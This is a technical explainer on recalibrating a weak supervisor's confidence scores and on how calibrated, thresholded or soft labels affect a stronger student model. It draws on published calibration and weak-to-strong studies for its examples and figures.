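A formula can work with few labels, but if its shape is wrong, more labels can't fix it. Khan and Misri (2026) show both effects in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, using 1,065 questions and a model that chooses from a list of options. They sorted the questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a separate map in each, and averaged the groups' ECEs. Temperature scaling lowered this average from 0.143 to 0.089 with ten labels per group, but only to 0.078 with up to 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels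 per group and reached 0.046. Getting the error below 65% of its original value took 10 labels per group for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 80 for isotonic regression. These label counts are rough, since one group had only 25 items and a language model wrote and labelled all the questions.

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an image classifier. Cutting the calibration set from 5,000 labels to 250 raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.024 with temperature scaling, and from about 0.011 to about 0.035 with two calibration maps that are more flexible.

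### Where isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling

In the standard reference, *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained nine kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from each of eight yes/no problems. They then fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on separate calibration sets that doubled in size from 32 cases to 8,192, with ten trials per problem. Platt scaling gave a lower average squared error for all nine classifiers when the calibration set was smaller than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. From 1,000 cases on, isotonic regression was always at least as good. In a companion paper on boosted decision trees, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), they put the point where isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling for those models at about 2,000 cases.

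They also found that some classifiers, including the small neural networks of the time, were already well calibrated. For these, neither map helped much even with thousands of labels, and small calibration sets made the predictions worse. The table above shows why, since its supervisor needs no correction and any change to its scores makes them worse. Burns and colleagues considered their weak supervisors well calibrated already, so leaving the scores alone is a serious option when gold labels are few.

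Even with thousands of gold labels, isotonic regression is no longer the obvious choice. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that spline calibration, which fits a flexible but smooth curve, did much better.

### What Kumar and colleagues showed about fitting

According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), Platt scaling and similar formulas need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² to reach a calibration error of ε, provided some setting of the formula is that accurate. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average gold label in its bin, needs a number proportional to B/ε² for B bins, because each bin needs its own labels, as in the calculation of 1,800 labels above.

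They proposed a hybrid that needs about 1/ε² + B:

1. Fit Platt scaling or another formula on the gold labels.
2. Divide its outputs into B equally full bins.
3. Replace each output with the average output in its bin.

Averaging outputs takes far fewer items than averaging labels, because the outputs in a bin are close together while the labels are zeros and ones. The last two steps don't use labels, so in weak-to-strong training they could use scores from the pool, leaving every gold label for the first step.

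The test of the hybrid used 1,000 calibration images drawn from the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 validation set, repeated the draw 100 times, and measured the error on the full set. With 100 bins per class, the hybrid's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. On ImageNet it was five times lower. The hybrid gives only one soft label per bin, so its accuracy is easier to verify than plain Platt scaling's.

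### Using the same gold labels to train and calibrate the supervisor

Setting aside a few hundred gold labels for calibration can weaken the supervisor if it also needs them for training. Cross-fitting, the cross-validation procedure introduced earlier, uses every gold label for both purposes. With five folds, five temporary supervisors each score the fold left out of their training, and the map is fitted on these held-out scores. A final supervisor is then trained on all the gold items, and the map corrects its scores on the pool.

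Platt used three folds, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana followed him in their work on boosting. Using folds requires extra training runs, but these take little compute when the supervisor is small. The map is also slightly mismatched to the final supervisor, which trains on all of the gold data, because it is fitted to supervisors trained on 80% of it. One can instead keep the five supervisors and average their scores, but *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) notes that an average of calibrated predictions need not be calibrated.

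*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compares the options when 200 labels are available to fit both a flexible tree-based model and a correction to it. It averages the results over 20 runs.

| Use of the 200 labels | Log loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 for both steps, without holding any out | 1.388 | 64.9% | 0.332 |
| Half for each step | 0.620 | 68.2% | 0.096 |
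| Five-fold cross-fitting | 0.595 | 70.2% | 0.076 |

Most of the gain comes from not reusing labels directly, and cross-fitting adds a little more.

Cross-fitting the supervisor still uses every gold label to fit the map, so testing the map on those same items makes it look better calibrated than it is. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes this point and recommends leaving each fold out of both the supervisor's training and the fitting of the map. The size of the bias depends on the map. In Khan and Misri's data, the average ECE of isotonic regression was exactly 0 on the items used to fit it and 0.108 on held-out items. It is always 0 on the fitting items, because each output is the average label of the items that share it. For temperature scaling, the average ECE was 0.074 on the fitting items and 0.073 on held-out items.

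### Why ECE misleads on few labels

Even a perfect map gets a positive ECE when checked on fresh gold items, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. A chance gap averages about 0.8 standard errors in size, so with 500 gold labels in ten groups of 50, all about 80% accurate, a perfectly calibrated supervisor would have an ECE of about 4.5%. Some of the uncorrected classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had a lower ECE than that.

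In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE becomes less trustworthy as the correction improves. With fewer than 500 items, only a calibration error above 10% was reliably detectable, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000. They also used ECE to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for ten image classifiers, and this led to the best method for only three of them.Es­timating the error with bins that hold equal numbers of items, and adding bins only while accuracy keeps rising with confidence, led to the best method for seven.

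Khan and Misri show how to estimate the ECE that chance alone would produce. Their method keeps the supervisor's confidences and randomly marks each item "right" with probability equal to its confidence, or "wrong" otherwise. It then computes the ECE and repeats the process a few hundred times. In their group of 25 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would exceed an ECE of 0.195 one time in twenty, so the observed 0.154 was no evidence of a problem. In the group of 681, the same threshold was 0.052.

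One can also subtract the noise, using the bias-corrected estimate that Kumar and colleagues analyse. For a group with n labels and observed accuracy a, it subtracts a(1 − a)/(n − 1) from the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. With 50 labels and 80% accuracy, the subtracted term is 0.0033, the square of the 5.7 points from the start of this section. They prove that for a map with B different outputs, the number of labels needed grows with √B for the corrected estimate and with B for the uncorrected one.

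ECE can also be too low, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Kumar and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. That would require the supervisor's accuracy to change sharply between neighbouring scores, which is unlikely in practice, but they found a milder case on ImageNet. After Platt scaling, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins on 25,000 test images, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

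Errors can also cancel out across question types. Khan and Misri's model had an ECE of only 0.073 over all questions, but its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with many options and 5 points too low on most of the others. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 0.173. If the gold labels include the question type, they can be used to check calibration on each type without further labeling.

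### Choosing a map by log loss or Brier score

On fresh gold items, the average log loss and Brier score are unbiased at any sample size. Comparing two maps item by item also removes much of the noise from items that are hard under either map. Take the supervisor from the previous section, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 80% of the time. The raw score's log loss is 0.17 lower than that of the corrected score of 0.80 on a right answer and 1.39 higher on a wrong one. The average difference is 0.14 in favour of the correction, with a standard deviation of 0.62, so about 80 gold labels are enough for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Telling two similar corrections apart takes more labels, about 380 for T = 2.12 and T = 1.5, because their average difference is only 0.024.

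To measure calibration, *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) suggests reporting the percentage of the log loss or Brier score that recalibration removes, since neither score measures calibration by itself. In this example, recalibration removes 22% of the log loss, reducing it from 0.640 to 0.500. The recalibration must be fitted on different items from those used to compute the score, or the measure will be affected by the same noise as ECE.

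Log loss and the Brier score usually agree on which map is better, but not always. Khan and Misri's single temperature improved the log loss of the model's confidence from 0.694 to 0.660 but worsened the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219. Flattening all the confidences probably softened a few very confident mistakes, which dominate log loss, but made the other confidences less accurate. Separate temperatures for the four groups improved both scores. A disagreement like this is a good reason to look for subgroups that need different corrections.

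### A bootstrap interval for the temperature

The bootstrap estimates how much T would vary from one gold sample to another. Each of 1,000 rounds draws n items from the n gold items with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits T to them. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 1,000 fitted values are the ends of an approximate 95% confidence interval for T.

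For the supervisor that is always 95% confident, suppose it gets 40 of 50 gold items right. The interval then runs from about 1.3 to 3.9, around a fitted T of 2.12. In terms of labels, the corrected confidence could be anything from 0.68 to 0.90. With 400 right out of 500, the interval for T narrows to about 1.8 to 2.5. Khan and Misri's intervals show the same effect of sample size (a T below 1 means the scores weren't confident enough):

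| Items in the group | Fitted T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 681 | 0.75 | 0.64–0.82 |
| 270 | 4.20 | 3.59–4.54 |
| 89 | 1.03 | 0.75–1.41 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.88 |

An interval that includes 1, like the third, means that the gold labels don't show a need for any correction.

If each multiple-choice question supplies four yes/no items, the 400 labels from 100 questions aren't independent. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole questions, and cross-fitting should keep all of a question's items in the same fold.

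The interval covers only sampling error. Khan and Misri saved their model's probabilities to four decimals, so many were exactly 0, which has no logarithm. Replacing the zeros with a billionth gave the T of 4.20 in the table, but replacing them with 0.00005, half the rounding step, gave 2.25, far outside the interval. Saving the logits avoids the problem.

### When people disagree about the gold label

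A larger gold set doesn't help if its labels record the wrong thing, such as the majority vote instead of the full spread of human answers. The harm from fitting on majority votes, which the previous section gave as averages, varies a lot with the data. Compared with temperatures fitted to the full spread, Dogah's majority-vote temperatures raised the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.003 for three image classifiers on photographs from CIFAR-10H. For three language models on sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, the increase was 0.045 to 0.053 on a first set and 0.074 to 0.134 on a second. The result on the second set is weak evidence, since the models got only 50% to 53% of its three-way questions right.

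Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, ran a fairer comparison on the same two sources, fitting both temperatures on the same calibration items with the same log loss. The Brier gaps were 0.002 and 0.004 for two image classifiers and 0.017 and 0.020 for two language models. This supports the suspicion that Dogah's figures for sentence pairs overstate the effect, though the models also differed. The remaining effect still matters: for one language model, the ECE against human answers was 10.6% with the majority-vote temperature and 3.2% with the one fitted to the full spread.

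As expected, a single randomly chosen annotation per item worked just as well, with an ECE of 2.8%. It is also the best use of a fixed budget. If the budget covers N annotations, with m per item, the variance of the average label in a confidence group is

(m × variance between items + variance between annotators on the same item)/N,

which is smallest at m = 1. For fitting a map, 500 items with one annotation each are better than 100 items with five.

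Checking the map against majority votes won't show whether it fits the full spread of votes. In a simulation by Tao and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE measured against majority votes from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE measured against the full spread from 6.3% to 9.6%. More flexible maps don't help, because they fit the majority votes even more closely.

Whether the spread of annotators' answers is the right target depends on the task. If the student should predict what people prefer, the soft labels should reflect their disagreement. If the question has a factual answer and some annotators get it wrong, the majority is usually closer to the truth, and a map fitted to individual answers would make the soft labels underconfident.

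## What changes when the student is given hard labels or only the confident ones?

Recalibration can help the student only if it changes the training set. It often doesn't, because many pipelines convert the supervisor's probabilities to hard labels or keep only the items on which the supervisor is most confident.

### What recalibration leaves alone

Temperature scaling doesn't change the supervisor's top answer, so hard labels thresholded at 0.5 stay the same. A student trained on these labels therefore has the same training set with or without temperature scaling, and any difference in its accuracy comes from randomness in training.

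A strictly increasing map also preserves the ranking of items by score, so a student trained on the k highest-scoring items gets the same items after recalibration. But on yes/no tasks people usually select by confidence in either answer, which is the larger of q and 1 − q. Temperature scaling preserves this order too, while Platt scaling may not. With a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −0.6, Platt scaling lowers a "yes" scored 0.95 to 0.71 and moves a "no" scored 0.10 to 0.15, which is a confidence of 0.85. The "no" therefore overtakes the "yes" in confidence. Selecting a fixed number of items from each end of the score ranking avoids the problem, because the map doesn't reorder the scores.

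With three or more possible answers, even temperature scaling can change how items rank by confidence. Suppose the supervisor gives one item's top answer 0.73 and nearly all the rest to a single rival, and gives another item's top answer 0.79 with the rest split evenly between two rivals. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first item now ranks above the second. Each item keeps its label, but a top-k selection could contain different items.

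Isotonic regression creates ties, so a top-k selection may have to choose arbitrarily among hundreds of pool items with a corrected score of 1. Breaking the ties by raw score restores the original selection.

### Moving the threshold

An offset can change hard labels. Platt scaling gives a probability of 0.5 at the logit −b/a. For the slope and offset above, that logit is 1.2, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.77, so every item scored between 0.50 and 0.77 flips from "yes" to "no".

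Even many flips raise label accuracy only a little, because the flipped items are about as likely to be positive as negative. If the map is right, an item with a raw score of 0.70 is positive 46% of the time, so flipping its label cuts the chance of error from 54% to 46%. If a fifth of the pool has raw scores between 0.50 and 0.77, spread evenly in logits, flipping all of those labels raises label accuracy by about 3 points.

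One can also skip the map and tune the threshold directly, by trying each possible cut-off on the gold items and keeping the one with the fewest errors. This assumes nothing about the shape of the miscalibration, but it can easily pick a bad cut-off when the gold set is small. On the ten gold items used earlier to illustrate isotonic regression, cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.65 each get eight right. Isotonic regression doesn't settle the choice either, since its output is exactly 0.5 from 0.30 to 0.62. The two methods share this ambiguity because the point where an isotonic map crosses 0.5 is always a cut-off with the fewest errors on the gold items.

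Only the gold items that fall between two cut-offs help to choose between them. If a fifth of the pool falls between 0.50 and 0.77, only about 20 of 100 gold labels help to determine whether the threshold should move from 0.50 to 0.77. If 43% of the items in that range are positive, the threshold should move, but about one in five samples of 20 would favour leaving it at 0.50. Platt scaling uses all 100 labels to place its cut-off, so it's usually the safer choice with a small gold set. Whichever method sets the threshold, its accuracy needs checking on other gold items, because the best of many cut-offs looks more accurate than it is on the items used to choose it.

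### Unequal costs and known class balance

The threshold that minimises errors isn't always the one people want. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs four times as much as rejecting a right one. Labelling an item "yes" is then worthwhile only if

q > cost of a false "yes" / (cost of a false "yes" + cost of a false "no") = 4/5.

Temperature scaling changes some labels here because the threshold is 0.8 rather than 0.5. For the overconfident supervisor with T = 2.12, a raw score of 0.95 becomes a corrected probability of 0.8, so every item with a raw score between 0.80 and 0.95 changes from "yes" to "no".

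It's questionable whether the training labels should reflect how much worse a false positive is than a false negative. A student trained on hard labels cut at 0.8 learns to answer "no" to items that are probably positive, and if the relative weight of the two errors changes, someone has to relabel the pool and retrain the student. Training the student on soft labels and applying the threshold to its outputs is more flexible.

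If the share of positives in the pool is known, the threshold can be set without gold labels by marking the highest-scoring items "yes" until they make up that share of the pool. This corrects a bias towards one answer, but it doesn't minimise errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are positive, and the 100 highest-scoring items include only 40 of them. Matching the class balance then produces 60 false positives and 60 false negatives, or 120 errors, while labelling everything "no" produces only 100. Still, the student could learn to tell the classes apart only from the labels with 120 errors, because the other labels are all "no".

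Burns and colleagues instead applied class balance to the student. One of their training methods turns the student's own predictions into hard labels, using a threshold that makes exactly half the items in each batch positive. The balancing had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

### What a confidence cut-off promises

Recalibration changes how many labels pass a fixed confidence cut-off, whereas keeping the top k always keeps the same number. If confidence is calibrated, labels with confidence c are wrong 1 − c of the time, so with a cut-off of 0.9, no confidence level in the training set has an error rate above 10%. The overall error rate is one minus the average confidence of the labels kept, so if they average 0.96, about 4% are wrong. One can calculate this for any cut-off from the confidences in the pool, without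 further gold labels.

A cut-off applied to raw scores can let through many more wrong labels than expected. If a supervisor is always 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, all its labels pass a cut-off of 0.95, and a fifth of them are wrong. If the temperature that corrects this score also calibrates higher ones, a label needs a raw score of about 0.998 to have a 95% chance of being right.

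Confidence cut-offs are standard in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data, known as pseudo-labels. They are supported more by results than by theory, and *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls their justification heuristic. It also derives the bias that any cut-off introduces into a later regression that uses the labels. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that cut-offs treat confidence as perfectly calibrated. Training on hard pseudo-labels also pushes the model's confidence towards 1 even where a label is wrong, so confidence stops being a useful check in the next round. A fixed weak supervisor avoids this feedback loop, but the loop can return if the student starts relabelling the pool.

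Even with calibrated scores, a confidence cut-off can produce a useless training set. In the earlier Platt scaling example, only 20% of the pool is positive, and the corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.06. A confidence cut-off of 0.9 keeps only the 680 items scored 0.06, all labelled "no". These labels are 94% accurate, but the student would learn to answer "no" to everything. Selecting a quota from each class avoids this, though half the "yes" labels would then be wrong.

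Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to choose a cut-off for a target error rate when the scores may not be perfectly calibrated. Their scores came from a small network trained to judge the supervisor's chess moves, but the procedure works with any score. For each cut-off, they take the share of wrong labels among the gold items above it and add a safety margin of

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of those gold items and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than the total. They then use the lowest cut-off whose total is at most 10%. With 3,000 gold items and δ = 0.1, this was 0.895. It kept 16% of the pool, and the error rate there did stay below 10%. About 474 gold items scored that high, so the margin was 4.9 points and the observed error rate could be at most 5.1%.

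Strictly, the guarantee covers only a single cut-off chosen in advance, and they tried 3,000. When they corrected for this by dividing δ by 3,000, the lowest total was 15.1%, so no cut-off passed. They suggest trying fewer cut-offs, or choosing the cut-off on one part of the gold labels and checking it on the rest. A tighter margin would also help. For 24 errors in 474 items, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 6.6% at the same δ, rather than 10%.

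### Cleaner labels, but fewer of them

How much accuracy must the labels gain to make up for a smaller training set? Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, give an answer for a simplified case. They assume that, once the true answer is fixed, the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the features the student uses. Their upper limit on the student's extra error is then proportional to

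1 / ((1 − α − γ)√n),

where n is the number of labels kept, α is the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and γ is the share of "no" labels that are wrong. (The full formula also depends on the class balance and the complexity of the student.) If both shares equal e, the limit stays the same as long as n(1 − 2e)² does. By this measure, 10,000 labels that are 80% accurate are worth 3,600 perfect ones. The most confident 2,000 could never match that, even if every one were right.

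The same formula gives the accuracy that the selected labels need just to break even:

| Accuracy of all labels | Keeping the top 50% | Keeping the top 20% | Keeping the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 72% | 95% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% | Impossible |
| 80% | 92% | Impossible | Impossible |

Under the formula, keeping only the confident labels looks worthwhile only when the labels are very inaccurate. But the formula ignores that real supervisors make similar mistakes on similar items. A student can learn these mistakes however many labels it has, which is a reason to discard doubtful labels. The formula also ignores that the confident items tend to be easy, which is a reason to keep the doubtful ones.

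Burns and colleagues separately measured how much training on easy data hurts accuracy. They rated each item by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then trained students on correctly labeled sets of equal size with different difficulty limits. Allowing harder items generally raised test accuracy, although large models trained on easy items often did well. In chess, students trained only on easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

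In a related experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared two sets of chess puzzles with similar label accuracy, one drawn at random from the whole pool and the other weighted towards easy puzzles. Training on the easier set instead of the random one raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8%, but lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, selecting easy items lowers accuracy most when the student is much stronger than its supervisor.

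### Does selecting confident labels help a strong student?

Burns and colleagues reported the earliest direct evidence in a short appendix note. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped being useful at around 70% to 80%, both on language tasks and in chess. The break-even table predicts a similar pattern. The supervisors were already well calibrated, so poor calibration can't explain why the method stopped helping. Burns and colleagues described these experiments as preliminary and didn't fully tune the method.

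In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a range of cut-offs on mathematics problems. The supervisor answered each problem ten times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The students were about nine times the size of their supervisors. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training labels | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K |
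|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 27.2 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 62.4 |
| Confidence of at least 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 | 79.4 | 68.7 |
| At least 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| At least 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 | 80.3 | 71.1 |
| At least 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
| Gold labels | 33.2 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 75.7 |

Keeping only the confident labels can help, but too strict a cut-off hurts. When the Llama student was trained only on problems where all ten answers agreed, it scored 22.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while its supervisor scored 23.8%. As the cut-off rose, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

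Smaller differences in the table mean little, because the MATH test had 500 problems and each score near 30% therefore has a standard error of about 2 points. The kept answers were also the winners of a ten-way vote, which probably explains part of the gain. On GSM8K, the Llama student gained 4.2 of its 5.1 points at the loosest cut-off. On MATH, it gained nothing at that cut-off, so selection itself seems to matter there.

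The best agreement cut-off on MATH was 70% for one supervisor and 30% for the other, which solved only 11% of the test problems. Calibration could make such cut-offs comparable, because 30% agreement may correspond to quite different accuracies for different supervisors. But it wouldn't show which error rate is best for the student.

To recover the harder problems, Shi and colleagues had the trained student answer the discarded ones, kept its confident answers, and trained a fresh student on these and the original filtered set. The best result on MATH rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, but this is weak evidence because only one of the five cut-offs they tried for the new answers beat the first stage. On GSM8K, the second stage helped more consistently, provided they filtered the student's answers.

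They also tried a yes/no version of SciQ, a set of science questions, with a supervisor that was 83.8% accurate. Selection raised one student's accuracy from 87.3% to 87.7% and another's from 88.6% to 89.4%. These small gains fit the earlier finding that selection helps little once the labels are fairly good.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared training on confident labels with training on an equal number of random ones, so that the amount of data would not affect the result. On general-knowledge questions, selecting by the supervisor's probability for its answer changed student accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.4 points across eight pairs of models, even though the supervisors were only 43% and 53% accurate. In chess, it helped in seven of eight pairs, usually by 1 to 3 points and once by 9.9. In mathematics, the change ranged from −0.5 to +1.1 points in the main experiments. Selecting by the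 supervisor's stated confidence instead worked worse in chess, where it lowered accuracy for four of the five students in one model family.

Even when labels are poor, selection is worthwhile only if the supervisor's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. Recalibration can't improve that separation, but a handful of examples can. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues put five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt before measuring its confidence, selection beat random choice for all eight pairs on general-knowledge questions, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

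Lang and colleagues improved the ranking differently, by keeping the items whose weak labels agreed with those of similar items. The labels came from simple rules, such as treating "good" as a sign of a positive review. On a set of restaurant and business reviews, the items kept this way had more accurate labels than items selected by confidence. Training on the selected items improved accuracy in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, model and method of combining the rules, with an average gain of 3.65 points across all 70.

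To choose how much data to keep, they trained a student on each of ten fractions of the data, from 10% to 100%, and compared the students on gold labels. For one common way of combining the rules, they repeated this with only 100 gold labels. The gains were broadly similar to those with the full validation sets, which averaged more than 2,500 items. So a small gold set may be more useful for choosing among a few trained students than for searching thousands of possible cut-offs, if there is enough compute for the extra training runs.

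### Is one confidence number too coarse?

Another criticism of cut-offs is that they use only the top probability, not how the supervisor divides the rest among the other answers. In *When Confidence Fails*, Liu and Liu (2025) found that when a model labels the pixels of an image, right and wrong predictions overlap heavily at high confidence, so no cut-off separates them well. *CoVar*, the follow-up by Liu, He and Liu (2026), adds a second measure, the variance of the probabilities given to the other answers. A low variance means that these probabilities are spread evenly, with no single alternative standing out.

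For K possible answers, a top probability p and a variance v, their analysis gives each prediction a penalty of roughly

−ln p + (K − 1)²v / (2(1 − p)).

Suppose two predictions over three answers both have a top probability of 0.6. If the other two answers get 0.2 each, v is 0 and the penalty is 0.51. If they get 0.39 and 0.01, v is 0.036 and the penalty rises to 0.69, the same as for a prediction of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. CoVar plots the two terms against each other, splits the predictions into a reliable and an unreliable group without a hand-picked cut-off, and gives doubtful predictions less weight in training.

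The derivation compares each prediction with an idealised version of itself rather than with the true answer, so it doesn't show that predictions with a low penalty are more often right. The support comes from experiments. With four gold labels per class, adding CoVar to an existing method cut the error rate from 5.9% to 4.8% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 50.6% to 47.5% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). On one image-labelling benchmark, CoVar beat its predecessor by 0.4 to 0.8 points. The model learned from its own predictions in all these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about a strong student with a weak supervisor.

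Including the variance of the other answers' probabilities in the penalty adds nothing on yes/no tasks, because there is only one other answer, so the variance is always zero and the penalty depends only on confidence. On multiple-choice tasks, gold labels allow a simple test of whether it helps. Among items with similar top probabilities, researchers can compare how often the label is wrong when the runner-up's probability is high and when it is low. If labels with a strong runner-up are wrong more often, a calibration map that uses only the top probability will give both groups the same confidence, which is too high for the labels with a strong runner-up and too low for the rest.

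## Why should accurate soft labels make a better student?

With soft labels, unlike hard ones, a calibration map changes the training target for nearly every item in the pool. Whether the new targets make the student more accurate depends on how training uses them.

### How hard each label pulls

Write p for the student's probability of "yes" on an item and q for the soft label. The usual training loss is cross-entropy:

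L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Training changes the student's logit z, where p = σ(z). The slope of the loss with respect to z simplifies to

dL/dz = p − q.

Each training step moves the logit against this slope, so the label pulls the logit up in proportion to q − p. When q − p is negative, the label pulls the logit down, towards "no".

| Label | Pull when p = 0.5 | Pull when p = 0.7 | Pull when p = 0.9 |
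|---|---|---|---|
| Hard "yes" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Soft label of 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Soft label of 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Suppose the true answer is "no" and the student starts with a 0.5 probability of "yes". A label of 0.99 pulls it toward "yes" with a force of 0.49, while a label of 0.70 pulls it with a force of only 0.20. One label of 0.30 on a similar item is enough to cancel the 0.70 label, but it takes two or three to cancel the 0.99 label.

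Recalibration weakens right labels along with wrong ones, though. If a supervisor is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time, correcting its confidence to 0.80 cuts every label's pull at p = 0.5 from 0.45 to 0.30. Right labels still outnumber wrong ones by four to one, and a larger learning rate would restore the original pull. Recalibration changes the relative pull of two labels only if their scores differ, so it should matter most when some scores are much more inflated than others.

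### A perfect copy gains nothing

There is a simple argument that none of this affects accuracy. If the student has unlimited data and can assign any probability to any item, training stops only when p = q everywhere, because the slope is zero nowhere else. The student then reproduces the corrected scores and answers "yes" wherever they exceed 0.5. Temperature scaling doesn't change which scores exceed 0.5, so the student gives the supervisor's original answers and has the same accuracy. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can change which scores exceed 0.5, but the student then gains only what a better threshold would have given the supervisor.

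Any further gain has to come from something that prevents the student from copying the supervisor. The student may lack the capacity to reproduce the supervisor's scores, have too little data to learn them, or be trained too briefly to match them. Pretraining may also already lead it to more accurate answers than the supervisor's.

Intuitively, calibrated labels help the student weigh the supervisor's judgment against what it learned in pretraining. Suppose the student's own evidence puts the chance of "yes" at 0.20, and the supervisor gives 0.99. If both numbers are accurate, the two make independent errors, and the starting odds are even, then Bayes' rule says to add the logits, which gives −1.39 + 4.60 = 3.21, a probability of 0.96. But if only 70% of items scored 0.99 are positive, the supervisor's logit should be 0.85. The sum is then −0.54, a probability of 0.37, and the student should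 keep its answer of "no". Gradient descent doesn't add logits this way, but a short training run on a pretrained model also combines what the model learned in pretraining with the information in the labels, and inflated scores give the labels too much weight.

### When the student has to average

The effect of limited capacity is easier to work out exactly. Suppose a student must give the same probability to 100 similar items because its features don't separate them. The supervisor scores 60 of them at 0.70, and 70% of these are positive. It scores the other 40 at 0.01, but 30% of these are positive. The student's probability settles at the average label, where the upward and downward pulls from the labels cancel.

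| Labels | 60 items | 40 items | Average | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.424 | No |
| After temperature scaling | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.43 | No |
| After Platt scaling | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Hard labels | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| True share of positives | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Yes |

Both maps are fitted to gold items with this same mix of scores. A student trained on the raw scores answers "no" and is right on 46 items, while one trained on the correct probabilities answers "yes" and is right on 54. The hard labels are the same in both cases, because 0.01 and 0.30 both count as "no".

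Temperature scaling isn't enough here because only the scores of 0.01 need correcting. The best single temperature, about 4.35, leaves the average on the wrong side of 0.5.

Hard labels also lead to the right answer in this case, so the example shows only that badly calibrated soft labels can be worse than hard ones. In other cases, calibrated soft labels are better than hard labels. Suppose 60 items have an accurate score of 0.55 and 40 have an accurate score of 0.05. The hard labels average 0.60, so the student answers "yes" for all 100 items and is right on 35. The soft labels average 0.35, so a student trained on them answers "no" and is right on 65.

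Averaging alone doesn't make a student better than its supervisor. In the first example, the supervisor gets 70 of the 100 items right because it can tell the two groups apart, which the student can't do. A student that averages does better than its supervisor only if the distinctions it ignores are mostly mistakes.

### What calibration leaves uncorrected

The first example also assumed that the corrected scores were accurate among those 100 items. Calibration on the whole pool doesn't guarantee this. To see what it does guarantee, take any feature h of the student's input, such as one that equals 1 for geometry questions and 0 for everything else. The labels pull on the weight of that feature with an average force of E[(q − p)h], where E denotes the average over the pool. Gold labels would pull with E[(y − p)h]. The difference is

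E[(q − y)h].

If this is zero, weak labels train the weight just as gold labels would, apart from noise. Calibration means that the average of y among items with score q is q. So if h depends only on the score, the errors cancel at each score and the difference is zero. For any other feature, working through one score at a time gives

E[(q − y)h] = −E[Cov(y, h | q)].

The right-hand side is the average covariance between the feature and the true answer among items with the same score. If the feature helps predict where the supervisor is wrong at a given score, the bias generally remains.

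Suppose the supervisor scores a batch of questions at 0.60, and 60% are positive, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Half are algebra questions, of which 80% are positive, and half are geometry questions, of which 40% are positive. Even a student that can tell algebra from geometry is trained on labels of 0.60 for both, so if it follows the labels, it answers "yes" to everything and is right 60% of the time. With labels of 0.80 for algebra and 0.40 for geometry, it would have learned to answer "no" on geometry and been right 70% of the time.

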